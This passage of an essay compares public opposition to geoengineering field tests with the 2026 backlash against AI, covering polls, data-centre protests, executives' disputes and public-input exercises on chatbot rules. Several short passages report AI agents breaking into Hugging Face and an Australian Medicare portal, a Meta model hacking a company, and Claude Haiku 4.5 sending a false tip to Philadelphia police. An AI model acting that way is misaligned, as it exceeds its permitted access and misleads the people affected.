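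Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and north-western Russia. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations, and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* describes the technology as a "mega-technofix" that risks catastrophe. At the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation announced that it and Harvard had decided not to fly that year. More than 30 Indigenous organisations later signed a letter asking Harvard to abandon the project, which ended in 2024.

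Opponents also accused Harvard of sidelining them, but the Saami Council objected to much more than that. In its petition *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard*, the Council recalls telling the committee that there were no acceptable reasons for conducting the project "in Sweden or elsewhere". An earlier conversation might have been friendlier, but if the Council had said the same thing, Harvard would still have had to give up the flight or go ahead over its objection.

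### The Alameda test and the records released later

The California test comes closest to the usual story of experts dismissing the public. The University of Washington ran it with SilverLining, which promotes research on solar geoengineering, and the research institute SRI International. On 2 April 2024 they began spraying tiny sea-salt particles across the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay.

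According to *A trial of cloud-brightening technology sparks controversy in a California city*, city officials said they learnt the full details only from the New York Times, which reported that the researchers had kept the details "tightly held" because the work might be controversial. In early May the city ordered a halt to the experiment, citing possible health concerns and a breach of the museum's lease. A consultant to the university had concluded in March that the museum's existing permits were enough.

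The city then had the spray checked, and its experts found little or no risk. The council still voted unanimously on 5 June to end the experiment, as the Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reports, so safety was probably not the deciding issue. The lease gave the council a legal reason to refuse, but the mayor, Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft, had complained about learning of the experiment from a newspaper and wanted to know where the technology was "leading to".

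*Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show* (Hiar, 2025), published by E&E News in July 2025, draws on more than 400 documents from the university. It quotes a text message sent in August 2023, before a meeting with museum officials. The unnamed sender wanted help with an air quality review before approaching the officials, but would "avoid scaring them overly". That November a communications strategist told the team that there would be "no mention" of the Alameda study when a reporter from National Public Radio visited. The broadcaster later said that the researchers had discussed the study with its reporter, who covered it five months afterwards, so the team evidently did not follow the instruction fully.

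The documents also showed that, if the Alameda test succeeded, the team hoped to brighten clouds over 3,900 square miles of ocean, an area larger than Puerto Rico, with effects "readily detectable from space". The university replied that team members had already mentioned possible open-ocean tests in scientific papers, though such papers do little to inform a city council. It also said the team had no plans for studies that would alter the weather. Daniele Visioni, an atmospheric scientist at Cornell University, thought even the larger test was unlikely to do so.

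The secrecy damaged the project. Sarah Doherty, its director, wrote to colleagues in June 2024 that using federal aircraft "isn't going to happen any time soon". The secrecy may also have caused the opposition, but nobody knows how the council would have voted if it had received a full account early on. Michael Brune, an environmentalist who lives in Alameda, had attended a demonstration as an adviser to one of the donors, but he had not heard of the larger test either. He called the engagement with local leaders "subpar" and the controversy "pretty predictable".

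### What funders did in 2025 and 2026

Private donors paid for much of the cloud research, and in 2021 the team told them that "public perception challenges" were a risk to the project. The Quadrature Climate Foundation, linked to a London hedge fund, had given $5 million to the university and nearly $11.9 million to SilverLining. After the disclosures, Quadrature's chief science officer told Hiar that the aim was for decisions about using the technology to be responsible and transparent. He was referring to its eventual use, but Alameda had complained about a test.

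Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder, has a £56.8 million programme on cooling the climate that pays for research on governance as well as the science. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes two of its studies, which found that strategic competition and national sovereignty tended to drive negotiations over deployment, and that negotiators often overlooked scientific experts. This kind of research addresses one of Watson's reasons for stopping, the lack of international rules, but it does not replace asking people near a test site what they think.

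Some of the field's discussions remain private. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports on a gathering of researchers, advocates and funders. DSG, a group that promotes public deliberation on solar geoengineering, attended meetings in Reykjavik that October and wrote in *Big ambitions, bigger questions* that it left with "mixed feelings" about the field's direction. Geoengineering specialists have more reason than most experts to be careful about holding private meetings.

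By then the opposition had also spread well beyond people who had followed the experiments. Florida banned attempts to alter the weather or climate in June 2025, and a member of Congress who wrongly blamed geoengineering for a deadly flood in Texas introduced a bill to criminalize it. Secret experiments did not create the false beliefs about aircraft trails, which had circulated for decades, but an email telling colleagues not to mention a test makes those beliefs harder to dispel.

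### Whether consultation would have saved the tests

| Test | Planned release | Consultation beforehand | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Water | Review panel and public workshops | The researchers |
| SCoPEx | Nothing on the first flight, calcium carbonate later | None with the Saami, by their account | Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation |
| Alameda | Sea salt | Left largely to museum staff | City council |

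Early consultation was more likely to have made a difference in Alameda than anywhere else. The risk was negligible, the officials' main complaint was that they had been left out, and the city had the power to permit the experiment. But an honest answer to the mayor's question would have had to mention the ocean test, and the council might have refused sooner. The experiments on voice suggest that an early hearing would have made the process seem fairer, even to people who disliked the outcome.

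SPICE was by far the most open of the three projects, but its test still did not go ahead, so consultation does not guarantee permission. Learning more does not reliably win people over either. Owen describes British focus groups, run by the social scientists Phil Macnaghten and Bronislaw Szerszynski, in which participants became more sceptical of solar geoengineering as they learnt about it. Even those who at first accepted it on certain conditions came to doubt that anyone could meet those conditions.

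David Keith, who had helped lead SCoPEx, sees this as a reason not to make research wait for public agreement. If every controversial topic needed a large-scale consensus first, he said in 2025, "I think that means we don't research topics". Sikina Jinnah, who had served on SCoPEx's advisory board, told Hiar that researchers must engage both local communities and the wider public. Researchers can ask for people's views without waiting for consensus, so the two positions conflict less than they may seem to. It is harder to decide what researchers should do when the people they ask say no.

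### Whether stopping them was a failure

The SPICE engineers did not get the data they needed to check their computer models, so they turned to kites and laboratory measurements instead. Other scientists doubted the data were worth collecting. Keith himself called the test a "very misguided way to start experimentation", because the cost of delivery was not the problem. In *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, Stilgoe (2015) rejects the usual account of SPICE as a failed experiment, because the dispute revealed what was at stake in geoengineering research.

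That reading is generous, and it comes from someone who had worked with the SPICE team. A public argument also does not make up for missing measurements. But a review has little value if it can only approve a project. This one uncovered a conflict of interest that some of the team had not known about, and the researchers made the final decision themselves.

It is harder to call the end of the Alameda test a success for anyone. The researchers lost their site, and the council rejected an experiment that its own experts considered safe. SilverLining hired a new public relations firm and considered making another proposal after the November 2024 election. A year after the vote, the mayor told Hiar that the researchers had not contacted her or city staff since.

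## Public opposition to AI and how developers answered it

Campaigners and officials stopped the geoengineering tests before most people had heard of the idea, but opposition to AI has grown in the United States, where many people already use it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots such as ChatGPT in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024. In the same survey, 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 per cent expected a positive one. Adults under 30 were more likely than older adults both to use AI and to expect harm from it.

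### When concern about AI rose

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results up to June 2026. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

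| Year | All adults | Under 30 | 30 to 49 | 50 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

The overall figure rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has hardly changed since. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December survey, so the rise came in the first months in which anyone could try such a system. The Pew Research Center (2026) notes that its 2021 question described AI slightly differently, but the results for 2021 and 2022 are almost the same, so the wording probably made little difference.

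Nothing companies did after the summer of 2023 can have caused the jump, which rules out most of the data-centre boom, the accidents with AI systems in 2026 and the remarks by executives that critics now quote. Companies' earlier conduct could have contributed. People may have judged AI by their experience of social media companies, much as Europeans in the GM focus groups judged new crops by their experience of BSE, but Pew's question cannot show whether they did.

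Although the total has been steady, concern has risen by 13 points since 2023 among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Later events could well have caused the rise among the young, and the most obvious candidate is work. The share of under-30s who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026. If executives' arrogance caused the rise in concern among the young, it is unclear why concern fell among people aged 50 to 64 over the same period.

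Pew's question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone mildly worried in 2023 and furious in 2026 would have given the same answer both times. Some other polls suggest that feelings are hardening. The headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) refers to a survey from September. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, based on almost 6,200 interviews, also describes concern as growing rapidly, and found people willing to vote against candidates over the issue.

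Polls on the speed of AI show less change. In February, 63 per cent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In a poll released in October by the research centre AP-NORC, 64 per cent said it was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The two pollsters worded the question differently, so this comparison could miss a small change. Wording matters a good deal, since a September poll of voters reported in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) put the share at only half.

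### Protests over data centres

People can have these concerns and still use chatbots, so such worries count as unease. The backlash is easiest to see in the opposition to data centres, the large buildings of computers where companies train and run AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that 61 per cent of Americans opposed new ones in their area, up from 49 per cent four months earlier. Opinion of AI itself barely changed over the same period. In the spring, 42 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, according to the centre's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, compared with 39 per cent in the later survey.

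Opposition to local data centres was highest among people under 30, at 70 per cent, and majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents were also opposed. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in October found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed having one in their own community. In the same poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

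People have acted on these opinions. *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Reuters count of 142 demonstrations against data centres in 42 states in July 2026. In early September, hundreds of people protested outside a hotel in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where technology executives were speaking at a G20 event. Dozens of local governments in the state had adopted moratoriums or stricter zoning rules. The Republican governor of Texas, which has the second-most data centres of any state, had proposed tougher rules during a close re-election race. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* reports that public opposition has already stopped projects worth billions of dollars.

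Data centres probably attract this opposition partly because local people can stop them by persuading the county to refuse planning permission, whereas one person giving up a chatbot has no noticeable effect on the company. In the GM dispute, a few British supermarket buyers could similarly remove a product that most shoppers had no strong feelings about.

Opponents have also gone to court. In November 2026, Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups had sued five companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit cites warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. Four days later, according to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI over a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The state alleges that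 inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable.

A few people have gone further than protests and lawsuits. Wired reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after an alleged threat from an activist. Such threats show how angry a handful of people are, but they are very weak evidence of public opinion.

### The dispute of August 2026

In August 2026, AI industry leaders argued publicly about who was to blame for the industry's unpopularity. On 10 August, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He found it "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom" and could not understand why people who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He thought everyone should have a personal "superintelligence", meaning an AI more capable than any human, and that this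 would increase employment over time.

Zuckerberg criticised other developers. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, went further and argued that warnings by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had contributed to the public backlash, especially against data centres. He urged Amodei to be a more positive advocate for the industry. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, also thought that Anthropic's account of the risks had made the public more afraid. His remark appears in 凤凰网's *美国年轻人为何越来越讨厌AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wired article about the dispute.

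Amodei replied in a series of posts, covered most fully in a Ukrainian article by Сизов (2026), *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»*. He agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a serious problem, but denied that warnings by him or other AI leaders were the main cause. He said his writing had given about equal space to risks and benefits. He saw the underlying problem as "a crisis of trust", in which ordinary people distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry, and suspected them of looking for new ways "to screw them over" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*). He thought a fairer criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the large benefits they promised, such as curing cancer.

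Each man's explanation suited his own position. Zuckerberg's essay presented Meta as the company that would put AI in the hands of individuals. Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. Amodei's explanation cleared his own warnings of most of the blame. That is no reason to reject either explanation, but both need checking against the polls.

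The timing supports the complaint about warnings more than Amodei allowed. The jump in concern came in the first half of 2023, or soon after. In May 2023 he, OpenAI's Sam Altman and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But ChatGPT reached the public in the same months, and Pew's surveys cannot separate the effects of the two. Warnings from AI leaders also began long before 2023 and continued after it. According to Platformer, Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, and Amodei described several nightmare scenarios in a January 2026 essay. Overall concern was about the same in June 2026 as three years earlier.

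If people had distrusted companies and governments for many years, that distrust alone also cannot explain why concern about AI rose so suddenly in 2023. ChatGPT may have triggered the concern by making AI hard to ignore, and distrust based on the record of earlier companies may have shaped what people expected from it and how they reacted.

Some executives have since changed what they say. Amodei once warned that AI could replace half of white-collar jobs but, Quiroz-Gutierrez writes, has more recently described it as a multiplier of jobs, and Altman said that year that a "jobs apocalypse" was unlikely. People who heard both versions may wonder whether the forecast changed because of new evidence or because the old one was bad for business. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) had reported in March the argument that some executives are sincerely worried, and that their candour might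 partly make up for slow regulation. If they are worried, asking them to sound more cheerful would mean asking them to mislead people.

### Whether better messages would help

In 2026 the Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-leaning think tank in Washington, tested whether different messages about AI would change people's minds. According to the Chinese summary of Wired's article, the messages made no marked difference to people's opinions of AI's effect on society. This suggests that the industry's tone isn't the main problem, since a different message ought to change people's minds if it were. The result resembles that of the GM experiments of 1999, in which leaflets and brochures hardly changed anyone's attitude.

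The result counts against both sides of the August dispute. If messages have so little effect, optimistic essays are unlikely to win people over to AI, and a few gloomy interviews are unlikely to have turned them against it. But one message in a survey is much less exposure than several years of headlines, so the test cannot rule out that repeated warnings had some influence.

Other tests have found larger effects. The Rainey Center, a policy organisation, reports that every piece of information it tried made voters more favourable to data centres. Telling them that modern data centres reuse their water for up to a decade raised net support by 31 points. The Center concludes that the opposition rests on misinformation, which "crumbles when voters get the facts".

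That is the deficit model in its original form, and it may be partly right on this narrow point. Someone who opposes a data centre only because they think it will drain the local reservoir can reasonably change their mind on learning that it won't. But polls of this kind usually record people's answers moments after they read the favourable facts, whereas in a real planning dispute they would also hear from neighbours and campaigners. The survey was also about data centres, while Searchlight asked about AI's effect on society, which no single fact can settle. In referring to "the truth about water and power", Rainey also suggested which answer it preferred.

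Campaigners also test messages. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, an essay on the site of the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to groups that survey people to find out what will turn them against AI. It reports that a British group had tried various alarming messages and that warnings that AI will cause human extinction had largely failed. This is some evidence against the theory that talk of doom created the backlash.

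Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers similar evidence. In July and August the firm played messages to conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. The most effective case for safety rules began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described the Hugging Face break-in, and then turned to future catastrophes. Participants apparently found distant dangers easier to believe after hearing about familiar ones.

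### Jobs, creators' pay and electricity bills

According to the Chinese summary, the Wired article sided with neither Baker nor Amodei, and argued that people oppose AI mainly because it has begun to change jobs, education, creative work and the places where they live, and they expect to be worse off as a result. Several polls support this. McClain and Park found that 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and only 5 per cent expected more jobs. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control.

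Creative workers object more specifically to how companies trained their models on books, pictures and music, often without paying the people who made them. The Chinese summary cites surveys in which Americans said that technology companies should pay the creators whose work they used. A company can answer this objection only by paying or by explaining why it should not have to, not by adopting a warmer tone.

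The complaints about data centres are just as practical. In *What's in It for Me*, a study by the centrist think tank Third Way, people worried about higher energy bills, water supplies and environmental damage, and doubted that the buildings would bring many worthwhile jobs. They would accept data centres only if their communities gained a lot and did not bear the costs. Melisande Timblin, a protester in Chapel Hill, also questioned the jobs, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that developers "sell them a big lie" because most of the work ends when the building is finished.

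A company could offer a town a new school, but it has no obvious remedy for other worries, such as people's fear that their work will stop mattering. Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 69 per cent of adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. Almost two-thirds agreed that AI would undermine their sense of purpose by replacing humans in most tasks.

Some of the industry's answers address material complaints. Zuckerberg's essay promises that Meta will build its own power supply wherever it invests, restore more water than it uses by 2030 and start a fund for communities near its data centres. It mentions Richland Parish in Louisiana, where teachers received a $50,000 bonus in 2026 from the extra tax revenue. Third Way's findings suggest that offers like these are more likely to win support than slogans. University of Virginia researchers asked more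 than 3,200 adults what investments would win their support, and warn that this support is likely to be "costly and scarce".

The industry has also tried advertising. Sorg (2026), in *The Data Center Industry's PR Blitz Is Backfiring*, describes a television commercial claiming that data centres pay their own energy costs so that "North Carolina families don't have to". Mitzi Parrott, whose land may border a proposed data centre, did not believe it and correctly guessed that the industry was behind it. She already had a strong reason to object, so her response does not show how the commercial affected other viewers. But her response resembles those of British focus groups in the 1990s, in which official reassurance about GM seed reduced support.

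### Remarks that critics heard as dismissive

Critics of the AI industry have collected statements they saw as dismissive of the public. The table lists some of these statements with the critics' interpretations.

| Who spoke | What they said or did | What critics inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, August 2026 | Called the talk of other developers "so filled with doom" | He thinks a sunnier message will win people over |
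| Amodei, August 2026 | Blamed "a crisis of trust" | He treats a problem with the product as a problem of feeling |
| Data-centre advertisers, summer 2026 | Said local families would not pay for the energy | The industry hides behind friendly advertising |
| Altman, September 2026 | Praised AI as "magic of intelligence in a bottle" while people protested outside | Executives do not hear the objections |

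Wilkins (2026) gives the harshest reading in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, arguing that executives reduce the backlash to a trust problem they hope to overcome with "a little razzle-dazzle". As evidence that Meta's promises are hollow, he mentions that its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had recently berated an employee. TechRadar columnist Benedict Collins agreed with Amodei that AI has a crisis of trust, but wrote that this is "because it can't be trusted".

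Some of this criticism goes further than what the developers said. Wilkins says that Zuckerberg lambasted anyone who criticises the industry's positive vision, but Zuckerberg's sentence about doom was aimed at people who build AI. His essay also lists job losses and the effects of data centres among "many important concerns". Apart from the promises to towns near data centres, its main answer is to spread superintelligence so widely that no person or institution holds too much power, which someone worried about losing her job could still find dismissive. Amodei conceded that companies had not delivered what they promised, which someone brushing off the public would not usually volunteer.

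Attributing opposition to what people have been told can also sound dismissive. Baker thinks Amodei frightened people, the DeepLearning.AI essay blames propaganda, and the Rainey Center blames misinformation. Each may be partly right, but all three leave out the possibility that people looked at their own electricity bills and their children's job prospects and reached a sensible conclusion. Officials made the same mistake in 1999 when they blamed media hysteria for the opposition to GM food.

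Companies and investors also monitor their opponents. Tech Policy Press' *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* quotes a job advertisement from Data Center Watch, a group that counts the projects local opposition has blocked or delayed. The group was seeking researchers to search social media and other sources for "political risks emerging from local opposition to data centers". Political committees focused on AI had by then spent more than $50 million on the 2026 congressional races. Residents who learn that researchers are reading their posts as political risks are unlikely to feel heard in the way they hoped.

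### Slow disclosure in Australia and Philadelphia

Two incidents in 2026 led to a more serious complaint, that companies took months to tell the people affected. In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

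In July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in a review of unintended actions by its models, and called the impact of those actions minimal. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

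The prime minister objected to the breach, while the police objected to the delay. Part of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic had noticed what its model had done, so the company was not simply keeping quiet. But a company that takes weeks to notice such an act cannot promise the police that it will report the next one quickly.

The harmlessness of the sea salt did not satisfy the council in Alameda, where officials had also objected to learning late about something others had done on their territory. Similarly, Anthropic's assurance that the impact was minimal did not address the Philadelphia police's complaint, which was about the delay.

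Neither case can explain much of the opposition recorded so far. Pew's latest survey on concern about AI ended on 28 June, before the tip in Philadelphia and long before the Australian government knew of the breach. The cases may have affected opinion since then, and pollsters could find out by asking people whether they had heard of them and what they thought before and after. The cases have already given governments a concrete reason to demand prompt reporting.

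### Countries where people like AI more

Axios describes fear of AI as largely an American phenomenon. It cites a 2025 Stanford University report in which over 80 per cent of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has said this difference is helping China innovate faster.

The first claim is too strong. The same Stanford report put Canada at 40 per cent and the Netherlands at 36. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of Italians and Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16 per cent of South Koreans. Italy has no AI executives as famous as Altman or Amodei, though Italians can read what American executives say. It is therefore hard to attribute the American figure to those executives' manner or warnings alone.

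The countries also differ in too many other ways to isolate one cause. People in a fast-growing economy may expect a new technology to make them richer, as earlier technologies did for their parents' generation. The Chinese government censors the media, and survey respondents there may be less willing to criticise something it promotes. Neither explanation fits South Korea well, because it is rich and has a free press. None of these surveys measured whether people thought companies or officials listened to them, so they cannot show whether AI is more popular where experts seem less dismissive.

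### How far dismissiveness explains the opposition

The most relevant polling is on trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67 per cent had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters do not trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that people disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence on lawmakers. In November, Millman (2026) reported in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* that distrust of the largest technology companies ran across party lines.

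These findings fit the theory that people distrust AI companies because they feel ignored, but they fit other explanations equally well. People may distrust the companies for wanting to automate their jobs, or they may have disliked AI first and then come to distrust anyone who sells it. The GM experiments found signs that dislike of the technology led to distrust. Testing these explanations for AI would take a similar study that asks the same people over time whether they think companies listen.

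On the present evidence, developers' dismissiveness is a poor explanation for the general level of concern about AI. Most of the rise in concern came in a few months of 2023, before the conduct critics complain about, and people mainly say they worry about what AI will do to their work and their lives. Dismissiveness could have contributed more to the rise among young adults since then, though the prospect of fewer jobs explains that rise at least as well.

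Having no say is a better explanation for some of the anger over data centres. Third Way found that Americans regard them as "inevitable but undesirable" and don't trust technology companies or government to protect their interests. Wynne similarly described people who reluctantly depend on institutions because they see no alternative. Opposition to local data centres grew by 12 points in four months while opinion of AI stayed much the same, which suggests that the buildings, and how companies and officials handled them, had a separate effect. The polls do not show how much of the opposition came from the bills and how much from having no say. A developer could find out by giving some communities a real power to refuse and comparing them with places that had only been promised the money.

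## What public engagement on AI has changed

While residents fought data centres through planning votes and the courts, AI companies were asking the public how chatbots should behave. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each run such exercises since 2023, and governments have asked the public about regulation and copyright. Most of these exercises are documented well enough to trace what people said to a decision, or to the point where managers or officials stopped using it.

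### Anthropic's public constitution, 2023

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. A model uses a set of written principles, the constitution, to judge which of two answers to a prompt is better, and those judgements steer further training. Anthropic's staff wrote the original constitution, borrowing from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 the company and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried letting the public write a constitution.

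For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI. The invitation, quoted in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), was to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants cast 38,252 votes on short statements and could add their own after voting 30 times. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, 275 statements remained.

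The researchers chose statements that had strong support in both of two groups, rather than those most popular overall. Software sorted participants into the groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers multiplied the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. If 95 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of a group half its size agreed with a statement, it would have the support of four-fifths of all participants but score only 0.475, well below the cut-off of about 0.72. Huang and colleagues chose this cut-off to give the public's list 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They then reworded each statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

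*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the objection that this is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements for the software to treat them as a group, so a small minority scattered across both groups gets no protection.

To test the effect of the public's list, the team trained two models in the same way except for the list. The two lists shared about half of their ideas, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Paid raters found little difference in helpfulness and rated the standard model slightly less harmful. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence,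 while the standard model declined to answer.

On opinion survey questions, the public's model was two to three points less representative of Americans than the standard model, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often gave answers that took no side. Participants had asked for impartiality, and an impartial model would be less likely to express their opinions.

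Nobody directly measured whether the model in the experiment followed the principles, which limits any claim that the public influenced it. *C3AI* (2025) listed this as a question researchers had yet to investigate. The raters were also paid workers from a separate platform, so the comparison cannot show whether the participants would have recognised their own wishes in the result.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from this research, a line encouraging respect for disability rights. In January 2026, the company published a new constitution (Fortune, 2026), which replaced the list of separate principles with a long document explaining the company's reasoning. Anthropic wrote that it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but described no public vote or panel. The new format would also make the 2023 exercise difficult to repeat,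 because people can vote on a one-line rule in seconds but would need something closer to a citizens' jury to judge an argument about how to weigh honesty against kindness.

### OpenAI's grants and its survey of 2025

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each to design and test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Its sample questions were about what a chatbot should say, such as how to present disputed views, and OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding.

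Andrew Konya and colleagues had more than 1,500 Americans develop guidelines for chatbot answers about medical advice, vaccines and wars (*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, 2023). The process took two weeks and cost about $10,000, and at least 70 per cent of every demographic group they measured supported the guidelines.

Early in 2024 OpenAI said it would set up a team to build public input into its models. A year later it updated its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced the update, mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people and said the company wanted much broader public input in future.

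OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) followed that August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, all of them able to read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts on contentious subjects and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If OpenAI was counting pairs of answers, a random ranking would have matched about half the time. It would also help to know how often participants agreed with one another.

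Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes for internal review. The company adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. Changes to the rules at the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which users cannot override, were the least likely to be adopted.

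The public influenced the defaults, within limits that OpenAI set. OpenAI published the participants' answers, so outsiders can check what people said, but the review was private. OpenAI also conceded that it had not shown participants the final proposals, and that a process with so many automated steps might not be legitimate enough. *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the things OpenAI is investing in.

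### Meta's community forums

Meta's exercises came closest to the methods of a jury. Meta had already worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, on citizens' assemblies about climate misinformation. In October 2023 it held a Community Forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing material, discussed it in small online groups and questioned experts. Most participants found it acceptable for a chatbot to draw on past conversations and behave in human-like ways, as long as users knew. A second forum in 2024 covered AI agents.

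Stanford asked participants for their views before and after the forum, which makes it better evidence of how deliberation affects opinion than Anthropic's vote or OpenAI's survey. It is weaker evidence of public influence, because participants were discussing how to run an AI assistant that Meta had launched the month before the first forum, and the company treated their conclusions as advice.

### Two juries that a regulator used

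Lay people had a clearer route into policy on a narrower question, how organisations should explain decisions made with AI. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, was preparing guidance on this and helped commission two citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester, with 36 members in all. The jurors considered cases where a more accurate system might be harder to explain. They put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought an explanation mattered at least as much in recruitment and criminal justice.

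The regulator and the Alan Turing Institute published the guidance in 2020, and it tells organisations to fit the explanation to the setting. That advice came both from the juries and from companies at separate meetings. As with the British workshops on nanomedicine, the juries met before the sponsor had written its document.

### The British copyright consultation

Much of the material that developers train their models on is under copyright. In December 2024 the British government asked whether the law should change and set out four options: leave it alone, require a licence in every case, allow training freely, or allow training unless the owner had opted out. Ministers said from the start that they preferred the opt-out, combined with more openness from developers.

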